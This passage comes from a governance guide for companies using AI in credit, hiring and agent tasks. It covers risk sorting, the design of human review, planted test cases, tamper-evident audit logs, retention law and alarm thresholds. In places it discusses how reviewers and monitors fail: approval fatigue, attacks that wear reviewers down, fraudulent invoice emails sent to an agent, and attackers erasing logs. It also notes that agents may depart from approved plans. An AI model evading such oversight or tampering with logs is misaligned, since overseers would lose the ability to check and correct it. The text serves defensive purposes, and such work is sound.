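The technician ranking would probably meet every test in the table that applied to it. The example company would struggle to argue that the ranking falls outside even California's rules, because nobody reads the applications below the top 20, so the tool makes the decision on those applicants.

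### What the legal lists leave out

Credit and hiring appear on the EU, California and Colorado lists, but ordinary production code and invoicing agents mostly don't. An agent that pays suppliers doesn't decide who gets a loan or a job. Colorado's statute also excludes routine operational decisions, cybersecurity and fraud prevention, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). Code can come under these laws indirectly, for instance when a developer changes the credit model, but a script that cleans up customer orders does not.

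These laws exist to protect people from unfair or unexplained decisions, so the gap is understandable, but it makes them a poor guide for deciding which uses need full review. A company that reviewed only the listed uses would have let through both PocketOS's coding agent and the 400,000-euro payment.

The legal lists work better as a minimum. If a law that applies to the company covers a use, that use gets full review, whatever the answers to the four questions. All other uses still go through the questions. The company should do this before the legal duties start, because applicants and borrowers can already be harmed.

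### How widely to draw the line

The main objection to a broad test is that it gives too much work to the people who have to apply it. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), submitted to Colorado for the US Chamber of Commerce, argues that parts of the October draft went beyond the statute and were infeasible. It also objects that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs. The Chamber represents businesses that would have to pay, but it is right that nobody can judge a rule's burden without figures. By contrast, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy group EPIC, objects that the law exempts many likely users of automated decisions and gives individuals no right to sue.

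Inside a company, the objection is strongest where full review would mean checking every action. The example company's agent takes 200 actions a day. Checking them all at five minutes each would take nearly 17 hours, which would occupy two full-time reviewers, mostly with approving address lookups. Checking only the 40 daily actions on supplier invoices takes three hours and 20 minutes, so the agent can stay in full review without a person checking everything it does.

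Whether those three hours a day are worth the money depends on how good the reviewers are and how likely fraud is. The time adds up to about 833 hours a year, or 33,000 euros at 40 euros an hour. If the reviewers halve the ordinary errors that now slip through, they save 22,500 euros, which leaves a net cost of about 11,000. If the review would also stop a 400,000-euro fraud, it is worth that cost when the yearly chance of such a fraud is about 3% or more. If it would stop only half of such frauds, the chance would have to be at least about 5.5%.

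When the company is unsure whether a tool needs full review, it should start with full review and set a date to reconsider. If the tool is harmless, its owner complains about the delay within weeks and someone can move it to a lighter review. But when a dangerous tool misses full review, nobody complains until the harm is done.

### Sorting the example company's 52 uses

Seven of the 52 uses need full review, 15 get spot checks and 30 are ordinary use. The table shows all seven and a sample of the others.

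| Use | Deciding answer | On a legal list? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring applications to pay by instalments | Access to credit | Yes, for individual borrowers | Full review |
| Ranking customers in arrears for the collections team | Access to credit and its terms | Possibly, in Colorado | Full review |
| Screening job applications | Access to work | Yes | Full review |
| Ranking field technicians (no. 31) | Access to work | Yes | Full review |
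| Writing production code | Can change live systems | Mostly no | Full review |
| Agent: supplier invoices | Can move money | No | Full review |
| Agent: emails to customers about bills | Can commit the company | Only if it decides credit terms | Full review |
| Scoring equipment dealers for sales visits | None serious | No | Spot checks |
| Routing customer questions | None serious | No | Spot checks |
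| Writing product descriptions | None serious | No | Spot checks |
| Taking notes in internal meetings | None serious | No | Ordinary use |
| Tidying emails | None serious | No | Ordinary use |

The arrears ranking is the least obvious of the seven. It only provides a suggested call order, but the collections team offers repayment plans to the customers it reaches, so a customer ranked low can miss a chance to avoid default. Colorado's adopted rules expressly include loan servicing and debt collection, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Whether they cover this ranking depends on how much it affects the terms a customer gets.

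The agent has two entries because its two jobs have different consequences. It can send a payment to a criminal when handling invoices, or promise a refund the company doesn't owe when writing email.

### When to sort again

The result holds only while the facts behind it stay the same. New access is the most urgent reason to sort a use again. A meeting assistant that could only read calendars needs to be sorted again before it gets permission to send invitations to customers. A change in how people use the output matters just as much, though IT systems won't record it. At the example company, the sales team uses the scores in the dealer spreadsheet only to decide whom to visit. If a manager starts using them to set dealers' payment terms, the spreadsheet needs full review from that day.

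The owner should also repeat the questions when the supplier changes the model or turns on a new feature, when someone links the tool to another AI system, when volume rises sharply, and when a human check stops because the person who did it has left. The owner should do the same after an incident or a near miss, and when the first applicant or borrower from a new country or state appears.

Legal changes can affect whether a use needs full review even if the company has changed nothing. The ones to watch now are the Commission's final guidelines, its yearly review of Annex III and the court's decision on Colorado. Some deployers of high-risk systems will also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before deployment, and update the assessment when relevant facts change. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that this duty starts on 2 December 2027 and that the Commission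 is taking comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027. A company can use the same triggers to update this assessment and to reconsider whether a use needs full review.

Uses can also move down to lighter review, but only after a real change, such as removing an agent's permission to make payments. A year without incidents isn't a good enough reason. For a hiring screen, it may only mean that nobody has looked at the rejected applications.

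## Setting up human review that catches errors

All seven of the example company's full-review uses depend on people checking outputs before they take effect, but these checks often fail. A reviewer may trust the software too much, have too little time or information to spot a mistake, or spot it but lack the authority to correct it. The company has to design the review to address these problems and then measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

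### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads people to follow wrong advice and overlook problems the software didn't flag, according to a summary of earlier research in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). A credit reviewer might confirm a decision to refuse the baker credit because the model recommended it. An invoice reviewer might miss a supplier's new bank details because the agent marked the invoice as normal.

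Reviewers' bias towards accepting AI suggestions gets worse when disagreeing takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. A review screen creates the same problem if approving takes one click but overruling requires a written explanation.

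Time pressure has a similar effect. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, points out that reviewers often have many cases and a tight schedule (Hindi, 2025, in *Green*). If the example company allowed one hour a day for its 14 or so daily credit refusals, reviewers would have about four minutes for each, enough to read the score but not the bank statements.

Some reviewers never see the information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports about AI agents that work with files, and links 105 of them to problems with user review. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code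 the script contains.

When errors are rare, reviewers get little practice at catching them. If 0.5% of the example company's supplier invoices contain errors, a reviewer who checks 40 a day, or 200 a week, sees about one error a week. That reviewer may never see a 400,000-euro fraud, so the company can't tell from their daily work whether they would recognise one.

A long run of harmless requests also causes approval fatigue, the habit of approving without reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid participants used a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary request. Only 143 participants, or 13.6%, blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic sells the agent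 and used the result to justify replacing most of these prompts with an automatic check. The participants also weren't risking their own code. But software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described the same habit in their own work, including skipping reviews when short of time.

Attackers can exploit this fatigue. Google DeepMind researchers expect attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

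Finally, a reviewer may notice a problem and let it through. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues interviewed HR and banking professionals who saw their role as representing their employer and put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. The professionals also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI recommendation.

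### Experiments in hiring and lending

Many employers rely on human review to catch biased recommendations. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how well such a review works. They asked 528 people in the US to choose three of five job candidates for interview, with four minutes for each set. Every set had two white men and two Asian, Black or Hispanic men with similar qualifications, plus one unqualified candidate. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations so that they could control how biased the recommendations were. The analysis covered 1,526 sets.

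Without AI advice, participants favoured the white candidates for high-status jobs 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the other candidates. When the AI's bias was milder, based on that of real AI models, participants' choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. In some conditions, the advice influenced even people who rated it as poor.

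The four main candidates were about equally good, so participants who followed the AI never had to choose a clearly worse one. This makes the result less surprising, but it also shows why reviewers struggle to catch bias. Each recommendation looked reasonable on its own, and the pattern appeared only across many decisions. Professional recruiters may do better than online volunteers, although hiring experience made no clear difference in this experiment.

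Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals often ignored AI when choosing whom to hire or lend to. In 2023, 1,411 HR and banking staff in Italy and Germany each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and earned more if the applicant they chose performed well. One group had no AI, another had a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and the last had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had.

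Participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Yet the generic AI shifted their choices against women and Italians. The fair AI removed a bias against men that appeared in the group without AI, but participants' own preferences affected their choices as much as before. The researchers concluded that the main problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

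People followed the AI more closely in one experiment than in the other, but in both, human judgement failed to filter out the bias. Reviewers who often overrule the AI don't protect applicants if they overrule it in the wrong cases.

Field data from Denmark are more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 recruitment jobs at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal. Recruiters who searched the CV database themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions and then searched for more candidates. The recruiters decided for each job whether to use the suggestions, so the jobs may have differed in other ways, and one author works at Jobindex. Still, the result makes sense, because these recruiters couldn't see candidates' names, photos or gender, and they had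 to find candidates themselves as well as judge the ones the AI suggested.

Training may help too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants identified something, saw advice from an AI and could then change their answer. The rate of switching to a wrong AI answer was 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% among US military cadets. However, the cadets' training did not make them similarly willing to accept correct advice, and cadets differ from the public in many other ways.

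### The argument that human oversight can make things worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. The policies then make flawed tools look acceptable, because an agency can point to the human check instead of fixing or abandoning the tool. If something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the reviewer. Green would require agencies to justify the tool itself and show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt the tool.

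Defenders of human oversight say that it can correct errors and that it makes someone responsible. Corrêa's *Better together* finds both claims in the research on oversight and fairness. Responsibility is a good reason to keep a human involved even when the tool is accurate, since a refused borrower needs someone who can reconsider the case. But holding a reviewer responsible is fair only if they had a realistic chance of spotting the error.

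Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures could change.

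The 2026 analysis excludes simple predictive models, so it doesn't cover a conventional credit score. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier review by the same team, covered mostly older AI and found a similar shortfall of 0.23. Combining people and AI worked better than either alone when people were stronger than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. A reviewer is therefore most useful when they know something the software doesn't, such as that two customers share a name.

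Green's demand for evidence is reasonable, but most existing research can't meet it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks, so the company needs to test its own reviewers on its own cases.

### What a review costs and catches

The example company refuses 3,600 of its 12,000 credit applications a year. If each refusal takes 20 minutes to review, the work takes:

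3,600 × 20 minutes = 72,000 minutes = 1,200 hours a year

That is 4.8 hours per working day, or 48,000 euros a year at 40 euros an hour. Suppose 5% of the refusals are wrong, a higher rate than the one error in a hundred assumed in the first section. That makes 180 wrong refusals. If reviewers catch 40% of them, they correct 72 and miss 108.

Each corrected refusal takes about 17 hours of work and costs about 670 euros. If better information in the case file raised the catch rate to 60%, reviewers would correct 108 wrong refusals in the same number of hours. The company should therefore improve the file before it hires more reviewers.

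Reviewers also make the opposite mistake of overturning correct refusals. If they overturn 2% of the 3,420, then 68 applicants get credit they probably can't repay. That is almost as many as the 72 whose wrong refusals the reviewers corrected, so the company needs to track both kinds of error.

One person could do 4.8 hours of review a day, but the company should split the work between at least two people. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating people between tasks, sharing long or high-stakes oversight across shifts, and having reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. Two trained reviewers can also cover for each other during holidays, preventing a backlog that would leave less time for each case.

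### Choosing the design

#### Before or after the output takes effect

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three arrangements: a person approves each decision, monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong, or sets the system's goals and reviews overall results. Full review requires a person to approve every consequential output.

Reviewing some cases again later is still useful, because a reviewer may know more after a month. By then a supplier may have complained, or a refused applicant may have sent a corrected document.

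#### Every case, a risk-based share or a random sample

The table compares three ways to choose which credit refusals to review, on the assumption that 60% of the wrong refusals are among the 1,200 applications closest to the cut-off score.

| Refusals reviewed | Hours a year | Wrong refusals among them | Caught at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,600 | 1,200 | 180 | 72 |
| The 1,200 closest to the cut-off | 400 | 108 | 43 |
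| A random 360 | 120 | 18 on average | 7 on average |

Reviewing the refusals closest to the cut-off catches the most errors per hour, but it misses cases in which the model is confident and wrong. For example, a baker who is mistaken for a namesake with a default gets a very low score, so her application is nowhere near the cut-off. A random sample of all refusals catches few errors, but it shows how often the tool refuses people wrongly.

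Because a wrong refusal can do real harm, the example company reviews all 3,600 refusals and spends more time on those close to the cut-off. It also reviews a random sample of approvals. For the invoicing agent, it decides what to review by type of action, so a person checks every payment but no address lookups. The Singapore Consensus reports that Microsoft has argued for a similar approach, in which only higher-impact or uncertain actions go to a person.

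Grouping small decisions into one larger one can also reduce fatigue. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. Anthropic reports that its users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. The gap suggests that users read plans more carefully. It doesn't prove that they catch more dangers, since they may reject a plan because they want something different. The company still needs a separate check on any step that can't be undone, because an agent may depart from the plan.

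#### Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

*Trusting the Tool* summarises research finding that people rely less on wrong advice if they make their own decision before they see it. The reviewer reads the file, records "approve" or "refuse", and only then sees the AI's recommendation. If the two differ, the reviewer explains the final choice. This takes longer than checking a finished answer, but it gives the company a record of how often the AI changes reviewers' decisions and whether the changes are improvements.

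The method fails if the review queue contains only refusals, because reviewers then know the AI's answer before they open the file. The example company could mix in 400 approvals a year, which would take another 133 hours. Those files would also serve as the company's sample of approvals.

Explanations from the AI are a weaker safeguard. They can make people rely on it more, and they help mainly when checking the answer is much easier than working it out from scratch. For example, a reviewer who can open the record can check whose default led to "Refused because of a default in March 2024", but has nothing to check if the explanation is "Refused because of overall risk profile".

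#### One reviewer or two

If two reviewers each catch 40% of errors independently, together they catch 64%, because both miss only 36% (0.6 × 0.6). At the example company, they would correct 115 of the 180 wrong refusals, compared with 72 for one reviewer. The second review would take another 1,200 hours, or about 28 hours for each additional correction.

The real gain is likely to be smaller, because both reviewers see the same incomplete file and the second may relax after seeing the first one's approval. A second reviewer is most useful for a few high-stakes decisions, such as large payments, and should decide without seeing the first one's decision.

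#### Who may overrule, and at what cost

The reviewer should be able to stop an output without asking the tool's owner, who may have a target to meet. Approving and overruling should take the same number of clicks and need the same short explanation. Managers shouldn't judge reviewers by how many cases they close, because approving everything is the fastest way to close cases.

Someone also needs to check the cases where reviewers overrule the AI. In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, people overruled the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences about applicants. A written guide can list good reasons to overrule, such as a mistaken identity, an outdated document or relevant information the software didn't have. Each month, a second person can check a sample of overruled decisions for any that favour one group of applicants.

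### Measuring reviewers with planted cases

A planted case is a test file with a known error that the company puts in the normal review queue. Planted cases let the company measure what share of errors reviewers catch, which it can't do with ordinary records because they leave out the errors reviewers missed.

Good planted cases look like real mistakes. The company can start with old files in which it later discovered an error, change the personal details, and add new cases that each contain one wrong fact. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) used this method to test an AI reviewer on financial briefs. The planted errors included figures from an old period, another company's figures and transposed digits. In a credit file, the equivalents would be an outdated payslip, a loan default by someone with the same name, and an income of 24,000 euros entered as 42,000.

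Reviewers should know that the company uses planted cases, but not which files are planted. The system must prevent planted cases from having real effects, so that a test refusal never produces a letter and a test invoice never triggers a payment. The company should also plant cases in which the AI is right, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by overruling everything.

If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 60%, but with only 50 cases the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 46% to 72%. At those rates, reviewers would miss about 50 to 97 of 180 wrong refusals a year. If they caught 120 of 200 planted errors, the catch rate would still be 60%, but the interval would narrow to about 53% to 67%.

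Fifty cases are enough to show that a review is failing badly, but too few to rank the reviewers. If five reviewers get ten cases each and one catches six errors, the 95% confidence interval for that reviewer's catch rate is about 31% to 83%. The company should use the results to improve the review and tell reviewers what they missed. The professionals interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues complained that they never got this kind of feedback.

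The planted errors shouldn't be so common that reviewers become unusually alert. Adding 50 to 3,600 credit refusals makes little difference when 180 are already wrong. Adding 50 to 10,000 supplier invoices would double the number of errors, so the company should spread them over more than a year or accept that the test may overstate how many errors reviewers normally catch. It also needs to repeat the test, because people's behaviour changes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations at first but gradually returned to their earlier practice.

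Planted cases work best when the right answer is clear, as with the namesake's default. It is harder to plant a wrong judgement about whether an applicant would make a good technician, because experts may disagree. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes a similar problem in law, where it is hard to show that automation bias unduly influenced a reviewer if there is no agreed correct outcome. For hiring, the company can plant factual mistakes, such as parental leave counted as missing experience, and compare groups to look for bias.

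#### What a low overrule rate means

Suppose reviewers overrule 36 of the 3,600 refusals, or 1%. The tool may have wrongly refused only those 36 people, or it may have wrongly refused 180 (5%), with reviewers catching only a fifth of the errors. The overrule rate is the same in both cases, but in the second, 144 people are still wrongly refused credit.

Planted errors help show whether reviewers catch most mistakes or miss them. Reviewers who catch nearly everything should find at least 45 of 50 planted errors, while those who catch a fifth should find about 10. The catch rate also gives a rough estimate of how many errors the tool makes. If reviewers catch 60% of planted errors and correctly overrule 36 real refusals, the tool probably made about 36 ÷ 0.6 = 60 errors. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

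Anthropic's figures are ambiguous in the same way. Its users approve 97% of permission requests, which could be reasonable because most commands are safe. Only the test with the dangerous command showed that people were also approving requests they should have blocked.

### When something else works better than a reviewer

Human review adds little when people are worse than software at spotting the problem, or when the same safeguard can work automatically. In Anthropic's test, the automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers blocked six that it had allowed, so adding a person would have raised the total to only 943. The figures don't include how often the automatic check blocks safe commands, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

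Fixed limits work better when the company can describe the danger in advance. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sets out a useful order in which the system first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones automatically, and sends everything else to a person. The example company could block its agent from deleting a supplier record or paying an account whose details changed that week. These rules work as well on the two-hundredth invoice of the day as on the first, and they leave reviewers with fewer cases to read.

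Tests are better than case-by-case review for finding errors that appear only across many cases. A recruiter who reads one application at a time can't see that the tool ranks women lower, but comparing results by group can reveal it. Automated software tests can also run thousands of checks on a code change that a tired developer might approve after a quick look.

Sometimes the company should not use the tool at all. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a system that uses recorded job interviews to score each applicant's fit from 0 to 100. A reviewer has to watch the interview to tell whether a score of 62 is right, so the score saves them little work. If reviewers also miss most planted errors and the company has no reliable test for bias, it should ban that use until the supplier or the company can show that the scores are sound.

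## Keeping an audit trail and watching the system after launch

Reviewers miss some errors, so the example company also needs an audit trail to find and correct them later. Suppose the baker from the first section complains that the company refused her credit because of a default she never had. To check this, the company needs a record of the data that went into the scoring model, the version and instructions that ran, the output and the action that followed. It also needs a record of who reviewed the output, what they changed and why.

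*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an imaginary bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators need to know which model version and prompts were running, who had approved them and whether anyone had made an emergency fix. Real companies often have this information but can't put it together because it sits in separate developer tools, configuration files and email threads. Ojewale and colleagues therefore want approvals and waivers kept in the same trail as the technical records.

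### What a record contains

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes recording eight fields for every action an agent takes: the action the model proposed, the automatic rules that checked it, any human approval, the command that ran, its effect, the data and environment behind it, the software versions, and who delegated the task. Recording the proposal, the command and the effect separately is useful because they can differ. For example, an agent might propose a payment of 740 euros, a faulty connection might send 7,400 to the payment software, and the bank might reject the payment.

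With small changes, the same fields work for decisions about people. Here are two complete records from the example company.

| Field | Refused credit application | Agent's invoice action |
|---|---|---|
| Record and time | C-9312, 12 October 2026, 10:42 | A-39120, 13 October 2026, 09:06 |
| Inventory entry | No. 4: scoring applications to pay by instalments | No. 12: agent for supplier invoices |
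| What went in | Application for a €9,000 oven, three months of bank statements, credit bureau report (copies stored) | Email with a €7,400 invoice and new bank details; supplier's existing record (copies stored) |
| Model version | Scoring model 3.2 | Supplier's model, release of 2 September 2026 |
| Instructions and settings | Credit policy 14; cut-off score 550; bureau matching rule 5 | Agent instructions 8; may read invoices and propose changes and payments |
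| What came out | Score 412; recommends refusal; main factor: default in March 2024 | Two proposed actions: change the supplier's bank account, then pay €7,400 into it |
| Automatic checks | Bureau report matches on name and town: passed | New bank details: held for a person |
| Who reviewed it | Credit reviewer 2, 11:15 to 11:33; recorded "refuse" before seeing the score | Accounts reviewer 1, 09:40 to 09:52; phoned the supplier on the number already on file |
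| What they changed and why | Nothing; "default on bureau report" | Rejected both actions; "supplier has not changed banks" |
| Login used | Scoring service's own account; reviewer 2 released the letter | Agent's own account; an incoming email started the task |
| What followed | Refusal letter with reasons, sent 14:05 (copy stored) | No payment; supplier's record unchanged; email passed to security |

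The credit record contains the error the reviewer missed. The stored bureau report is for someone else with the baker's name, so its date of birth differs from the one on the application. Nobody should edit the record when the error is found. The complaint and the correction go into new records that refer to C-9312, so an outsider can still see what the reviewer knew on 12 October.

### Why a model's own explanation is not proof

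If someone asks a language model why it recommended refusing credit, it generates a new, fluent answer rather than reporting the calculation behind the recommendation. The model may write "insufficient income" because that is a common reason for refusals, even if a past default made the difference. An explanation written alongside the original recommendation has the same weakness. A simple scoring formula is easier to check because software can calculate exactly how many points each fact added or removed.

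If the company has stored the inputs, model version and settings, it can test the model's explanation for recommending that a credit application be refused. If the explanation cites a past default, the company can run the application again with the default removed. Language models can answer the same question differently, so it might run the application 20 times with the default and 20 times without it. If the model recommends refusal 19 times with the default and 18 times without it, the default made little difference, despite the explanation.

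This test needs copies made at the time, because by November the bureau may have corrected its report and the supplier may have retired the model. An agent's tool calls, the requests it sends to other software, also need to be saved when they happen. The agent's summary may say only "I updated the supplier's details", but the stored request and reply contain the account number and the accounting system's response.

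Experts disagree about whether to store a model's reasoning as well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls on developers to log it, including rejected plans. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models and versions, it can expose private or proprietary information, and the supplier's contract may forbid customers to log it. A company that may lawfully store the reasoning should do so for its riskiest agents. It can give investigators a lead, though they still need the record of tool calls to establish what happened.

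### Protecting the log

According to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, ordinary logs capture an agent's steps well enough, but a regulator may ask six months later for proof that nobody altered them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that an attacker who takes over an agent could erase the evidence, and that the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US standards agency, wants logs that agents can't tamper with.

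The audit log belongs in a separate account, where the agent can add records but can't change or delete them. The administrators who run the agent shouldn't be able to change or delete them either. Write-once storage, which blocks changes until a set date, enforces this even against someone with a stolen password. After that date, two people approve any deletion and the system logs it.

Chained hashes reveal any remaining tampering. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a record, and in a chain each hash also depends on the previous hash. In this toy version, the software multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the payment in euros and keeps the last three digits.

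| Record | Payment | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €480 | 000 | 480 |
| 2 | €7,400 | 480 | 760 |
| 3 | €1,250 | 760 | 570 |

Suppose someone changes the second payment from 7,400 to 740 euros. Its fingerprint becomes 100 (7 × 480 + 740 = 4,100), but record 3 still lists 760 as the previous fingerprint, so a checker finds the mismatch. A forger could avoid this by changing 7,400 to 1,400, which gives the same three digits. Real systems use much longer fingerprints, and with a standard such as SHA-256 nobody can find a matching forgery in practice.

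A chain can't expose a change to its last record, because no record follows it. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine of ten positions in the log but missed those to the final record. A forger who controls the whole log can also recalculate every later fingerprint, which in the example would turn 570 into 950. The company can guard against both problems by regularly sending the latest fingerprint somewhere the forger can't reach, such as to its outside auditor. Bindschaedler and colleagues also publish fingerprints on a blockchain, but they accept that chained hashes and write-once storage are enough for internal audits. A blockchain becomes useful when two organisations are in dispute and never agreed on a neutral record-keeper.

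This protection uses so little time and storage that neither is a good reason to go without it. In tests, mostly on simulated work, the full system added about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per action. At that rate, the example company's 50,000 agent actions would need about 26 megabytes a year, plus space for the stored documents.

A fingerprint of the log can't reveal an action that was never logged, so each month someone should compare the log with a record the company doesn't control, such as the bank's list of payments. If the bank made 812 supplier payments and the log contains 811, the company has to find the missing one.

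### How long to keep the records

*Article 12* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and major changes, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The article sets detailed minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, so companies must choose which fields to log for credit and hiring.

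US law requires lenders and employers to keep certain records whether or not they use AI. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.12 Record retention*, part of the fair-lending rule Regulation B, sets out how long lenders must keep them. The federal rule for employers is in eCFR's *§ 1602.14 Preservation of records made or kept*. California has required more of employers since October 2025, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). The state's definition of automated-decision data includes data used to customise a system for one employer, as quoted in Data Protection Report's *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (2025).

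| Rule | Who keeps what | Minimum period | Text or account |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Providers build in automatic logging | None set | artificialintelligenceact.eu |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Providers keep the logs | Six months | Help Net Security |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployers keep automatic logs under their control | As long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months, unless other law differs | European Commission |
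| US Regulation B | Lenders keep applications, information used to assess them, notices, reasons and applicants' written complaints of violations | 25 months after notifying the applicant; generally 12 for business credit; 60 days for some, including businesses with revenue above $1 million, or 12 months if the applicant asks in time | CFPB |
| US federal employment records | Employers keep applications and other hiring records | One year from the record or the personnel action, whichever is later | eCFR |
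| California employment rules | Employers keep applications, selection criteria and automated-decision data | Four years | Data Protection Report |

Both US federal rules extend these periods during legal proceedings. A lender that knows it is under investigation or an employer facing a discrimination charge must keep the records until the matter ends. The company therefore needs a way to pause automatic deletion for particular records.

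Meeting a legal minimum doesn't guarantee a usable trail. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12* lets a lender that decides mechanically from data typed into a computer keep only that data. If a clerk mistyped the applicant's income, the record would repeat the mistake, and the lender would no longer have the form that could reveal it. No row in the table covers the invoicing agent. Tax law usually requires companies to keep invoices, but not the agent's instructions or tool calls.

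Long retention conflicts with EU data-protection law, which lets a company keep personal data only as long as it needs them. Article 26 allows for this by letting other laws, particularly data-protection law, change the six-month minimum. A company that hires in both California and the EU should set a retention period for each type of record in each place, write down the reason, and delete records on schedule, rather than keep everyone's CV for four years.

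Personal documents are easier to delete if the company stores them apart from the log. The log keeps only a fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) of each document, so the company can delete a CV without breaking the chain that links the log entries. The fingerprint should cover the whole document. A century has only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so anyone could work out a date from its fingerprint by trying them all. Replacing names with codes also reduces the harm from a leak, although the data remain personal while someone holds the key to the codes. The company can keep anonymous statistics for years.

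The company can also encrypt each person's documents with their own key and destroy that key when the period ends, which makes forgotten backup copies unreadable too. It must also destroy any master key that someone could use to recreate the individual key. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this counts as erasure under EU law, since that depends on the country and on what the remaining data reveal. Ordinary deletion is safer where possible.

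A common format may eventually settle some of these choices. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging, had reached its final draft by June 2026, and that a European companion, prEN 18229-1, was out for comment. The European version of ISO/IEC 24970 is scheduled for publication in June 2027 (iTeh Standards, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*), and prEN 18229-1 in May 2027 (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*). Companies would then have about six months before the AI Act's duties for credit and hiring begin, so buyers should ask suppliers now which fields they can export.

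### Watching the system after launch

The audit trail also supplies the data for four regular measures: the error rate, the overrule rate, complaints and outcomes by group. To estimate the error rate, a second person rechecks a random sample of finished cases. The example company samples 360 refusals a year, or 30 a month. If 5% are wrong, the sample will contain only one or two errors a month, so the company should assess the error rate quarterly.

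The content of complaints matters more than their number, because many wronged applicants never complain. Each complaint should include the relevant record number, so that a reviewer can see whether several complaints involve the same version or rule. The company also compares approval and selection rates across groups every quarter, since a tool can disadvantage one group even when its overall error rate does not change.

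#### A worked alarm threshold

The overrule rate gives the quickest warning. On the figures in the previous section, the company's reviewers overrule about 140 refusals a year, rightly or wrongly, or about 12 of the 300 in a normal month. The monthly number will vary by chance, so the company sets one alarm at 19 or more overrules and another at 4 or fewer.

If nothing has changed and the cases are independent, the upper alarm has a 2.7% chance of going off in any month, which means about one false alarm every three years. The lower alarm would give a false alarm about once every ten years. The lower alarm matters as much as the upper one, because a sudden fall in overrules may mean that reviewers have stopped reading.

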